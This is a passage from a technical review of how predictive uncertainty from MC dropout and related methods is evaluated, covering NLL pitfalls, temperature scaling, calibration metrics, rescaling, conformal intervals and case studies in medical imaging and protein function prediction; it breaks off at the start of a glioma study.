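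The predictive variance is the noise variance plus the spread, which is the variance of the predictions across passes, so a larger spread can make up for a noise variance that is too small. Suppose that squared errors average 0.13 but the model fixes the noise variance at 0.05. A spread of about 0.08 then gives the best NLL, even if there is so much training data that hardly any epistemic uncertainty remains. Tuning a dropout rate by validation NLL can cause the same problem. The chosen rate may give good predictive intervals, but the spread then partly corrects for the wrong noise variance, so reading it as epistemic uncertainty would be a mistake.

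Deshpande and colleagues deliberately widened the posterior in that example. They got a similar result by tuning SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. The model was a straight line, but the data followed a curve. Of five learning rates, the one with the best NLL gave the worst approximation to the posterior. The exact 95% interval for the slope was −1.96 to −1.79, while SWAG's was −4.46 to 0.74.

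The problem can occur even when the model is correct, though a wrong model makes it worse. With a correct model and only ten data points, some approximations that were too wide still had clearly better NLLs than the exact posterior. Ten points can easily be unrepresentative, and a wider distribution may happen to put more probability near the true line. Widening it further eventually made the NLL worse. With enough data and a correct model, the exact posterior should have the better NLL, but Deshpande and colleagues point out that nearly every real analysis uses a model that is wrong in some respect.

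These examples are small, but large networks provide related evidence. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) used careful Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling to get close to the true posterior of popular deep networks, and found that the resulting predictions were systematically worse than those of simpler methods. If the posterior itself predicts poorly, a good score is weak evidence that a method such as MC dropout has approximated it well.

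### When NLL is the right score

The model with the better NLL can also have the worse RMSE. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100,000 points around the line $y=x$ with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. One model had the right line but assumed Gaussian noise. The other assumed Laplace noise, but its line was shifted by a constant 0.45. On 395,000 test points, the shifted model had the better NLL, 1.389 against 1.420, and the worse RMSE, 1.025 against 1.000. With so many test points, chance cannot explain either difference.

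A lower expected NLL means the predictive distribution is closer to the true one in KL divergence, whether or not the model is correct. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that NLL can be a compelling choice when the aim is to predict new observations. For example, a grid operator who needs the probability of each level of demand has good reason to compare models by NLL.

The argument does not extend to other aims. A researcher who needs only an accurate average should use squared error. One who wants to know how well a method approximates the posterior needs to compare them directly, for instance by using a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run on a small enough problem. Even two distributions that are close in KL divergence can have very different means and variances, because a tiny probability of an extreme value can change both. Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers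 state their aim before choosing a score to match it.

### Temperature scaling

The NLL has a similar problem in classification, where a more accurate model can score worse because its probabilities are too extreme. Temperature scaling, a simple adjustment after training, can reverse the ranking. It divides all the raw scores by one constant, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. In the earlier example, scores of 3 and 1 gave probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, which a temperature of 2 changes to 0.73 and 0.27. Temperature scaling doesn't change a single network's predicted class, so its accuracy stays the same.

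Suppose a two-class classifier A is right on 90% of images and always assigns its answer a probability of 0.99. Classifier B, with the same two classes, is right on 85% and always assigns 0.85. A has an NLL of 0.47 and B has 0.42, so B looks better. A temperature of about 2.1 reduces A's probability to 0.90 and its NLL to 0.33. B is already calibrated, so changing its temperature wouldn't reduce its NLL, and A now has the better score.

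Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues showed in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) that this happens with real image classifiers. The ranking of the methods, including which came first, could change with the temperature. Some apparent advantages also shrank after temperature scaling. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, an ordinary single network then came close to dropout and two other Bayesian approximations for most of the network designs they tried.

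They recommend comparing methods' NLLs only with each method at its best temperature. To avoid choosing the temperature on the same images they scored, they split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on one half and computed the NLL on the other. They swapped the halves and averaged the results over five random splits.

This removes one source of unfairness, but NLL still doesn't measure uncertainty alone. Across the methods, log-likelihood correlated with accuracy at above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it. NLL ranks classifiers largely by accuracy once each has its best temperature, just as it ranks regression models by RMSE once each has its best constant variance.

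*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals measured with light, warns that overconfident predictions can lead to a lower NLL. This is consistent with the proof that honest probabilities have the best expected score, because the proof compares different forecasts of the same outcomes by someone who knows the true probabilities. An overconfident model can still beat a calibrated one that is less accurate. If classifier A always gave its prediction a probability of 0.97 and was still right 90% of the time, its NLL would be 0.38, better than the 0.42 of the perfectly calibrated classifier B.

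Some recent comparisons still apply temperature scaling unevenly. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compares its own method with ten others on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. Its method includes temperature scaling and uses image features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. The MC dropout baseline averages ten passes through a small network trained from scratch, and the paper's description of it mentions no temperature scaling. The paper reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.010 for its own method and 0.044 to 0.102 for the others. We can't tell from these results how much of MC dropout's disadvantage comes from dropout itself and how much from the weaker features and the apparent lack of temperature scaling.

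### How many networks are a hundred passes worth?

A difference of 0.02 in NLL is hard to interpret, because its importance depends on the dataset and the network. Ashukha and colleagues therefore converted each method's score into a deep ensemble equivalent, the number of independently trained networks needed to match the method's NLL after temperature scaling. They trained 128 networks of each design on each of two datasets, measured how the NLL fell as they added networks to an ensemble, and interpolated between whole numbers of networks.

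The two datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They tested dropout in two network designs:

| Network and dataset | 10 dropout passes | 100 dropout passes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

A hundred dropout passes never performed as well as two independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that many popular methods need dozens of samples to match a handful of networks. This is true of SWAG, whose hundred samples matched between two and six networks, but it overstates how well dropout performed. Going from 10 to 100 dropout passes added the equivalent of only 0.1 networks in each case, so more passes would not have closed the gap. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the limit to the samples all coming from around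 a single solution, whereas independently trained networks reach different ones.

The numbers depend on where the dropout layers go. VGG16 had dropout only before its first two fully connected layers, near the output, because adding more made it perform worse. A network that works well with dropout throughout might gain more from repeated passes.

The deep ensemble equivalent also correlates with accuracy because it is based on NLL. A value near 1 shows that averaging the passes hardly improves the predicted probabilities, but the spread across passes may still help find likely mistakes. The NLL for classification uses only the mean probability, and two inputs with the same mean can have very different spreads.

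### Outliers and unstable rankings

One confident mistake can dominate a classifier's average NLL, as the earlier example of 100 images showed. In regression, the penalty grows with the square of the error. With a Gaussian, an error of ten predicted standard deviations adds 50 to the NLL of that example. In a test set of 50 houses, about the size of a Boston housing test split, one such error raises the average by 1, which is 20 times the published gap of 0.05 between MC dropout and deep ensembles on that dataset.

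Gal and Ghahramani's results suggest that such cases matter in practice. Their average NLL on Boston was 2.46, but the median over the 20 splits was 2.34. A few difficult splits therefore raised the average by more than twice the gap between the two methods.

The choice of training examples can matter even more when there are few of them. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on five regression datasets. For each training size from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 random training sets and retrained every method on each. They estimated the probability that MC dropout had a better average CRPS than deep ensembles. On the Energy dataset, this probability was essentially 1 with 50 training examples and 0.02 with 200, so the ranking reversed. On Concrete, it was 0.45 with 200 examples and still below 0.95 with 500, so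 even 50 repetitions did not clearly show which method was better.

Zhan and colleagues based these rankings on CRPS because NLL varied much more between training sets, at every size and for every method. NLL was especially erratic for single networks that learn their own noise variance, where in some runs the predicted variance collapsed towards zero and the NLL became extreme. CRPS is less sensitive to this because, for a narrow prediction, it grows only in proportion to the error.

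Using a different score does not make training itself stable. In a companion paper, *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with up to 2,000 training examples and examined how misleading a single run could be. For networks that learn a noise variance by minimising the Gaussian NLL, the CRPS sometimes became less stable as the training set grew, then stabilised again. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul, at the worst training size, only 6% of single runs of one such network scored within 10% of the average over repeated runs. Deep ensembles of such networks had similar peaks in instability, while the scores of MC dropout mostly became steadier as data were added. Training with a variant of the NLL reduced the problem, which suggests that the usual loss is part of the cause.

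These results weaken the general claim that deep ensembles beat MC dropout, at least for small datasets. They do not show that MC dropout is better, because the ranking changed with the dataset and the amount of training data. A paper that reports one run per method on a few hundred examples gives little evidence either way.

### Densities on discrete data

NLL can fail completely when a model predicts a continuous density for data that take only certain values. The model can then improve its score without limit by concentrating probability in ever smaller intervals around those values, as shown in two 2005 papers that Deshpande and colleagues cite.

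This trick works on the wine dataset in the regression benchmark because its quality ratings are whole numbers from 3 to 8. Suppose a forecast ignores each wine's measurements and puts a narrow Gaussian peak of equal weight on each of the six ratings. If each peak has a standard deviation of 0.001, the density at every possible rating is about 66 and the NLL is −4.2. Reducing the standard deviation to a millionth lowers the NLL to −11.1. MC dropout, which uses the measurements, has a published NLL of 0.93.

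Scoring probabilities instead of densities solves the problem. The probability of a rating of 6, for example, is the area under the density between 5.5 and 6.5, which cannot exceed 1. The forecast with six equal peaks then has an NLL of $\log 6$, or 1.79, however narrow the peaks are. A Gaussian forecast as accurate as MC dropout still has an NLL near 1.

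## How closely should the variance match the error, and can its scale be corrected?

The NLL depends on both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of their variances, so researchers also compare the variances with the errors directly. The scale of the variances is wrong if they are too large or too small overall, which can be corrected by multiplying them all by a constant. Their order is wrong if larger variances do not go with larger errors, and rescaling cannot correct this.

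### Errors that every pass shares

As noted earlier, the average squared error of the passes equals the squared error of their mean plus the spread. To derive this, write each pass's error as its distance from the mean plus the error of the mean, then square it. The distances from the mean add up to zero, so the cross term averages to zero and leaves

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t-y)^2 = (\bar{y}-y)^2 + s^2$$

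If the true value in the five-pass example is 2.7, the errors are 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. Their squares average 0.40, of which 0.36 is the squared error of the mean and 0.04 is the spread. An error common to all the passes changes only the squared error of the mean, so it cannot be detected from the spread.

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, describe the same problem in an ensemble of ten networks that predict river flow in western Canada. They split each network's error into a systematic part shared by all ten and a deviation of its own. The shared part cancels when two networks are compared, so the spread measures only the deviations. Errors in the weather data are one source of the shared part, because all ten networks receive the same input. The passes of a dropout network have even more in common, since they also share their weights.

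A learned noise variance can account for shared errors, because training fits it to the full error of each prediction. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) work out the effect on the predictive variance in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*. If the noise variances in the example matched the squared errors of the passes, they would average 0.40. Adding the spread would give a predictive variance of 0.44, while the squared error of the mean is only 0.36. The excess is twice the spread, because the squared errors of the passes already include the spread once and the squared error of the mean does not include it. A predictive variance that is too small therefore means the learned noise variances are too small. Tolloso and colleagues found this on new data, probably because the networks learned their noise variances from the much smaller errors on the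 training data.

### When spread and error should agree

The spread matches the error on average if the true value is exchangeable with the passes. The true value then behaves like one more pass, because swapping it with any of them would not change their joint probability distribution.

Let $V$ be the expected variance across passes, calculated with the divisor $T-1$. It equals half the expected squared difference between two passes. If the truth is exchangeable with them, the expected squared difference between the truth and a pass is also $2V$, which is the left side of the identity above. The expected spread, with the divisor $T$, is $(1-1/T)V$. Subtracting it gives the expected squared error of the mean:

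$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{y}-y)^2\big] = 2V - \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)V = \left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right)V$$

The extra $V/T$ appears because the mean of a few passes is itself slightly random. In the five-pass example, the unbiased variance is 0.05, so the expected squared error is 0.06. A squared error of 0.36 in one case does not rule out exchangeability, but an average of 0.36 over many similar cases would.

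This calculation assumes the true value is noise-free. If the comparison uses noisy measurements, the noise variance must be added, giving 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15 in the example.

Weather forecasters call this the spread–skill relation. They produce an ensemble of forecasts, for instance by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. "Skill" here is the RMSE of the ensemble mean, so lower is better, and "spread" is the square root of the average variance instead of the variance itself. Two machine-learning weather models, *GenCast* (2023) and *FourCastNet 3* (2025), use the ratio

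$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1}{T}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{skill}}$$

where $T$ is the number of forecasts in the ensemble. A ratio near 1 is consistent with exchangeability. If the forecasts have little systematic bias, a ratio below 1 means that they are too close together and a ratio above 1 that they are too far apart.

*Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) illustrates the relation in a case where its condition holds. It treats one forecast from a European weather centre's ensemble as the truth and compares it with nine others, using 240 start dates. Spread and RMSE matched well. The same check on dropout passes would test only the code, since the passes are exchangeable with one another whether or not the network is accurate.

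A ratio of 1 doesn't prove the forecasts are reliable, because faults can cancel each other out. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, simulated forecasts that varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 2, while the truth varied with a standard deviation of 1. They set the correlations so that spread and error still agreed. On days when the ensemble predicted something unusual, the truth tended to lie among the members closest to normal, so the ensemble greatly overstated the chance of extremes. They warn that adjusting a system until spread matches error can make its forecasts worse.

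### Even perfect variances correlate imperfectly with errors

A variance describes the typical size of an error, but each case provides only one error, which may happen to be small. Suppose all errors are normal with a mean of zero, and their standard deviation is 1 in half the cases and 3 in the other half. Even if the model reports every standard deviation correctly, the Pearson correlation between the standard deviations and the absolute errors, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, is only about 0.51.

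Each error equals $\sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable whose absolute value averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80. The standard deviations have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so their covariance with the absolute errors is 0.80. The mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the mean absolute error is about 1.60, so the variance of the absolute errors is 5 − 2.55 = 2.45. The correlation between the standard deviations and the absolute errors is therefore $0.80/\sqrt{1\times 2.45}$, or 0.51.

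The same steps work for any set of correct standard deviations. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the values of $\sigma$ divided by their mean, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;c}{\sqrt{c^2+1-2/\pi}}$$

If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 3, the correlation falls to 0.25. With normal errors, it stays below 0.80 however widely the standard deviations vary. A correlation of 0.3 could therefore be close to the best possible on a dataset where all cases are about equally difficult, but poor on one where difficulty varies a lot.

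The result also depends on which quantities are compared. In the original example, the correlation between the variances and the squared errors is 0.40 instead of 0.51, with the same model and data.

### Tests of order

Pearson correlation mainly tests order, although it also depends on how linear the relationship is. Multiplying every standard deviation by ten leaves it unchanged. Spearman correlation uses each value's rank instead of the value itself, so it depends only on order. It is therefore the same for variances and standard deviations, about 0.51 in the example.

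A sparsification curve shows how the average error of the remaining cases falls as the most uncertain ones are removed. The best possible curve, called the oracle, comes from removing the cases with the largest actual errors first. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between the two curves, usually divided by the average error of the full set. An AUSE of zero means that ranking the cases by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error.

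Suppose four predictions have absolute errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1, which average 2, and the model is most uncertain about the second. Removing the second prediction leaves an average error of 2, while removing the first, as the oracle does, leaves 1.33. The gap is 0.67, or 0.33 after division by the original average. If the first prediction has the next-highest uncertainty, it is removed next and the two curves agree from then on. The AUSE is the normalized gap averaged over the four points with at least one prediction left, which is 0.08.

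Like a correlation, AUSE has a best achievable value that depends on the data. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues calculated it for the true distributions behind their artificial datasets. It was 0.59 when the noise was constant, because the true uncertainties then contain no information about which errors are larger. It was 0.23 when the noise varied with the input.

Predictive spread can rank cases well by error even when its scale is badly wrong. For Gallant and Wilson's river forecasts, removing the 10% of cases with the largest spread reduced the RMSE to 29% of its original value, compared with 14% for the oracle, and the AUSE was 0.071. But when the cases were grouped by predicted flow, the errors were typically two to four times as large as expected from the spread. On days when the river exceeded its highest level in the training records, they were 18 times as large. Some of this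 gap is expected, because the spread leaves out noise and because grouping by observed flow tends to select days when the networks predicted too little flow. Removing the cases with the highest predicted flow instead reduced the RMSE to 35%, so most of the benefit of ranking by spread was available without any uncertainty estimate.

### Tests of scale

The simplest test of scale compares the average variance with the mean squared error. But variances that are too large in some cases can compensate for variances that are too small in others, as *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) points out. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) therefore sorts the cases by predicted variance and divides them into bins. In each of the $B$ bins it compares the RMSE with the root of the mean variance (RMV):

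$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_b-\mathrm{RMSE}_b|}{\mathrm{RMV}_b}$$

An ENCE of zero is perfect. Tolloso and colleagues use the same formula with the variance and the mean squared error instead of their square roots, which gives larger values when the model is overconfident. If the reported standard deviations are half what they should be, the ENCE is 1 with the square roots and 3 without them.

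Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, and about 90% of true values should fall inside it. Very wide intervals can always reach the target, so Harris and colleagues describe average interval width as a separate measure.

The table applies these tests to the example with true standard deviations of 1 and 3. The mean squared error is 5 in every row because only the reported uncertainties change.

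| Reported standard deviations | Average variance | Correlation with absolute error | ENCE | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 5 | 0.51 | 0 | 90% | 6.6 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 (half the correct size) | 1.25 | 0.51 | 1 | 59% | 3.3 |
| 2.24 for every case | 5 | none | 0 | 89% | 7.4 |
| 3 and 1 (reversed) | 5 | −0.51 | 1.33 | 71% | 6.6 |

Halving the standard deviations makes their scale wrong but leaves the correlation unchanged. Reporting the same value for every case gives a perfect ENCE and nearly correct coverage, but doesn't show which predictions are riskier. Overall coverage in that row is 89%, but the intervals contain nearly 100% of the true values in the easier half and only 78% in the harder half. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019), which introduced ENCE, recommends also measuring how much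 the uncertainties vary.

ENCE also depends on the number of bins. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* notes that a nearly perfect model's ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, and that outliers can distort the score. More bins leave fewer cases in each, which makes each bin's RMSE noisier, and this noise does not cancel because ENCE averages absolute differences. For 1,000 cases with normal errors, even a perfect model would score about 0.06 with 10 bins and 0.11 with 40. A comparison between two models should therefore use the same bins for both.

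Researchers disagree about which test of scale is best. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues prefer one that compares each of many probability levels, such as 0.2, with the share of true values that fall below the predicted quantile for that level. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared more measures on 26 datasets and found that the measures often gave conflicting results. They judged ENCE and a score that combines interval width with a penalty for low coverage to be the most dependable. They also warn that researchers could choose whichever measure makes their method look successful.

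For a classifier with a calibrated mean probability $m$, the squared error against the labels averages $m(1-m)$, the label variance from earlier, whatever the spread of the probabilities, so the spread should not match that error. In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) instead compares the passes with the true frequency of the class among inputs that receive the same distribution of predictions. By the identity above, their average squared distance from that frequency equals the spread only if the mean equals that frequency. If it does for every distribution of predictions, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean.

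### The dispute over Spearman correlation

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using Spearman correlation to evaluate uncertainty and recommend AUSE instead. In their tests, the correlation was often large on small test sets and approached zero as the sets grew. They think the correlation drops because inputs with similar uncertainties can have very different errors.

Their results give reason to doubt this. In one dataset, the standard deviation of the noise varies with the input. The formula above gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.50 between the true standard deviations and the absolute errors, and the Spearman correlation should be similar, but they report 0.03. On the two-group dataset described earlier, where the ensemble predicted the midpoint, its error was close to half the gap between the groups and its variance increased with the gap. The AUSE was 0.007, which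 means that sorting by variance put the errors in almost perfect order. The Spearman correlation should therefore be near 1, but they report −0.04.

More test data should bring a correlation closer to its true value, which would be zero only if the ranks of uncertainty and error were unrelated. The study's result is most likely due to a mistake in the calculation, so it is weak evidence against Spearman correlation.

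AUSE has an advantage over Spearman correlation when large errors matter most, because it penalises a model more for misplacing a large error than a small one, while Spearman correlation treats all differences in rank alike. Researchers still use both. Tolloso and colleagues report that the two measures agreed on which of their training methods ordered the errors better, and Ellmen and colleagues used a rank correlation for their protein models.

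### Correcting the scale

A single factor can correct variances that are all too small or too large by the same proportion. Let $e_n$ be the error of the predictive mean on held-out example $n$ and $v_n$ its stated variance. If every variance is multiplied by $c$, the average Gaussian NLL is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi c\,v_n)+\frac{e_n^2}{2c\,v_n}\right]$$

Its slope with respect to $c$ is

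$$\frac{1}{2c}-\frac{1}{2c^2}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e_n^2}{v_n}$$

The slope is zero, and the NLL lowest, when

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e_n^2}{v_n}$$

The best factor $c$ is therefore the average ratio of squared error to variance. Applying it lowers the NLL on the held-out data by $\frac{1}{2}(c-1-\log c)$, or about 0.81 if $c=4$. The factor must be estimated on held-out data because errors on the training data are usually smaller. This correction is the regression counterpart of temperature scaling and leaves the predictive mean unchanged.

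In the second row of the table, $c$ is 4, which restores the correct standard deviations. In the row with a constant value, $c$ is 1 and nothing changes. When the values are reversed, $c$ is about 4.6 and coverage rises from 71% to 88%, but the predicted uncertainty is still higher for the easier cases.

In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) tested the correction on MC dropout, using three network designs on four tasks, such as estimating a child's age from an image of the hand. The variance was too small in every combination of network and task, and the standard deviations had to be multiplied by between 1.26 and 3.98 (the variances by between 1.6 and 16). For one network in the age task, the 90% intervals contained only about 50% of the true values. The correction factor for that network was 2.54. With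 normal errors, standard deviations too small by that factor would give 48% coverage, which agrees with the observed figure.

After the correction, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of the true values in all the tests. Some narrower intervals became too wide, which can happen when the errors are not normal. Laves and colleagues also tried a small neural network to adjust each variance differently. It worked about as well as the single factor on three tasks, but did worse on the smallest dataset, probably because it overfitted the 600 images used for the adjustment.

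Gal and Ghahramani acknowledged in their appendix that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated and that its scale can differ between datasets. Rescaling also partly corrects for the arbitrary choice of dropout rate. In the last-layer formula, if the weights stay the same, changing the rate multiplies every spread by the same number, so a factor fitted to the spread alone cancels the change exactly. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) applies such a factor to networks trained without dropout, adding dropout only for the repeated passes.

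Rescaling the spread alone cannot properly replace a missing noise variance. Suppose the spread is 0.01 on half the inputs and 0.04 on the other, and the noise variance is 0.09 everywhere. If the spread is otherwise correct, squared errors average 0.10 and 0.13. The best factor is 6.6, which gives variances of 0.07 and 0.27. The first is too small, and the second is twice what it should be. Adding the noise variance before rescaling avoids this problem.

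Outliers can also distort the factor $c$. If 99 examples have a ratio of 1 and one has an error of ten standard deviations, its ratio is 100 and $c$ is 1.99, which nearly doubles the variance of every future prediction.

A constant scale factor also fails when larger variances underestimate the error more than smaller ones do. In Gallant and Wilson's river forecasts, the typical error grew approximately as the spread to the power of 1.3, so a tenfold increase in spread meant about a 20-fold increase in error. A factor that is right for small flows therefore makes the predicted uncertainty for large flows about half what it should be. They recommend a correction that depends on the flow.

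### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction corrects interval widths without assuming a normal distribution. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) describes the standard version, then adapts it to models of the forces between atoms. In the standard version, the user divides each absolute error on a held-out calibration set by the stated standard deviation, sorts the resulting scores and chooses one as the multiplier for new intervals.

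For a 90% interval and 99 calibration examples, the multiplier is the 90th smallest score. If it is 2.3, each new interval extends 2.3 stated standard deviations on either side of the prediction. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score.

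This guarantee doesn't require the truth to be exchangeable with the passes, so it holds even if the original variances are poor. Poor variances still make the intervals less useful, because using the same multiplier for every input leaves the order of the widths unchanged. The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. In the earlier example, intervals of constant width could reach 90% coverage overall and still fail much more often in the harder half. Ho and colleagues let the multiplier vary with an atom's surroundings so that the widths follow the errors more closely, but this gives up the exact guarantee.

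### When the data change

Rescaled variances and conformal intervals both rely on the relationship between error and uncertainty in the calibration data. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the errors triple while the stated variances stay the same, 90% intervals that were correct before would cover about 42% of the true values, assuming normal errors. The conformal guarantee would no longer apply, because the new images are not exchangeable with the old ones.

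Tolloso and colleagues observed such a failure in ensembles that predict the energies of molecules. They corrected the variances with an increasing curve, which is more flexible than a constant and converts each predicted variance into an expected squared error. For one type of ensemble, this reduced the ENCE from 0.43 to 0.15 on arrangements of atoms similar to the training data. On arrangements with higher energies, the same correction raised the ENCE from 3.0 to 8.1. The errors there were larger than any in the calibration data, and the corrected variances could not exceed the highest value on the fitted curve. The correction hardly changed the ranking of the variances, whose Spearman correlation with the size of the errors was 0.64 before and 0.63 after.

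## How well does the variance track errors on real tasks?

Even when the test data resemble the training data, the variance across passes ranks errors well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report correlations between uncertainty and error that range from about zero to above 0.8 in absolute value. Part of that range comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from how the researchers defined an error.

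### Brain tumours, pixel by pixel

Saumya B (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, tested MC dropout on segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. The data were 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with tumours. The network was a U-Net, which shrinks an image to extract its features and then expands them into a full-size map, with a dropout rate of 0.3. It ran 50 times on each test image to give the mean and variance of each pixel's predicted probability of being tumour. A pixel counted as an error if applying a threshold of 0.5 to its mean probability gave the wrong label.

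Saumya B trained four versions of the network, three of them with random flips, rotations or rescaling of the training images. Within each test image, the Pearson correlation between variance and error averaged 0.30 to 0.38, depending on the version, and the Spearman correlation averaged 0.11 to 0.12. Along the edge of the predicted tumour, both correlations were below 0.05 in absolute value. Saumya B concludes that variance is a poor proxy for segmentation error in this setting.

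The low Spearman correlation is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because errors were rare. Let $e$ be the share of pixels that are wrong, and let $A$ be the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one. This probability is usually called the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is 0.5 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one. If no two pixels have exactly the same variance, their ranks, divided by the number of pixels, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 1/12. The average ranks of wrong and correct pixels differ by $A-\frac{1}{2}$, so the Spearman correlation is

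$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,e(1-e)}\,\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Tumour made up about 1.7% of the pixels in a sample of the training images. Without the random changes in training, the network found 78% of the tumour pixels, and 86% of the pixels it marked were tumour. These figures imply that it misclassified about 0.6% of all pixels. At that error rate, even if every misclassified pixel had a higher variance than every correct one, the Spearman correlation would be only about 0.13. The published 0.11 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.92. This is an estimate from averages, but the other three versions give almost the same result.

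An AUC of 0.92 also overstates how useful the variance is, because most correct pixels lie in plain background, where the passes hardly differ. The variance averaged 0.003 to 0.004 over the whole image and 0.04 to 0.06 along the predicted edge. It therefore points to the edge of the tumour, where segmentation errors tend to concentrate, but it doesn't show which pixels along the edge are wrong.

Any measure is hard to test at the predicted edge, where the mean probability crosses 0.5 by definition. Unless the probabilities jump sharply between neighbouring pixels, all pixels near the edge have a similar and fairly high chance of being wrong. Saumya B suggests that predictive entropy or mutual information might do better at boundaries, but did not test either. Predictive entropy would probably have the same problem, because it depends only on the mean probability, which varies little near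 the edge.

### Variance against entropy in protein networks

Shen (2026) compared the two measures in *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes*, using the task of predicting proteins' functions from maps of their interactions in 24 human tissues, with one map per tissue. For each protein, a graph neural network, which passes information between interacting proteins, predicted yes or no for 121 possible functions. Shen trained versions with 2, 4 and 6 layers, averaged 20 dropout passes and calculated each protein's loss, the NLL averaged over the 121 labels. The table gives Spearman correlations on validation maps.

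| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and loss | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Predictive entropy and loss | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Variance and predictive entropy | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Shen explains the gap by noting that variance peaks when the predicted probability is near one half, while the largest losses come from confident mistakes. Confident mistakes do have low variance, because the variance is at most $m(1-m)$. But predictive entropy is also highest at one half and low for confident predictions, so the bound alone cannot explain why entropy did so much better.

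The more likely reason is that the mean probabilities determine the entropy but not the variance. Two proteins with the same mean probabilities have the same entropy, but one may have ten times the variance of the other because dropout changes its predictions more.

Entropy also has an advantage because it and the loss are calculated from the same mean probabilities. If a label's probability is calibrated, its expected loss equals its entropy. Shen makes this point when choosing entropy as the baseline for the rest of the study.

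Averaging over 121 labels makes the match much closer than it would be for one label. Suppose every label has a probability of 0.1 for one protein and 0.2 for another, giving expected losses of 0.33 and 0.50. If the labels are independent, chance typically moves each protein's average loss by only 0.05 or 0.06, so the second protein nearly always has the higher loss. With a single label, chance would move each loss by about 0.6, making the difference hard to see.

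This advantage is fair if the aim is to decide which predictions to distrust, since anyone who has the mean probabilities can calculate the entropy from them. But it makes the comparison weak evidence about whether the variance measures ignorance. A better test is whether the variance helps to predict the loss once the entropy is known.

If variance were related to loss only through entropy, its correlation with loss would be roughly the product of the other two correlations in the table. That product is 0.42 for 2 layers, 0.53 for 4 and 0.60 for 6, and the actual correlation is lower each time. Among proteins with similar entropy, higher variance therefore seems to have gone with slightly lower loss. This may be because averaging passes that disagree pulls the probabilities towards the middle and leaves them underconfident, but Shen did not test this.

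### Referring glioma cases to a doctor

*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* tested how useful the uncertainty is for deciding which patients' results a doctor should check. A single network outlined the tumour on 3D brain scans and predicted its grade, whether the IDH gene was mutated, and whether parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 were missing (1p/19q co-deletion). It was trained on 1,466 cases and tested on 236 from two separate public collections. The study used 30 passes at a dropout rate of 0.25 and measured uncertainty by predictive entropy and mutual information, not by variance.

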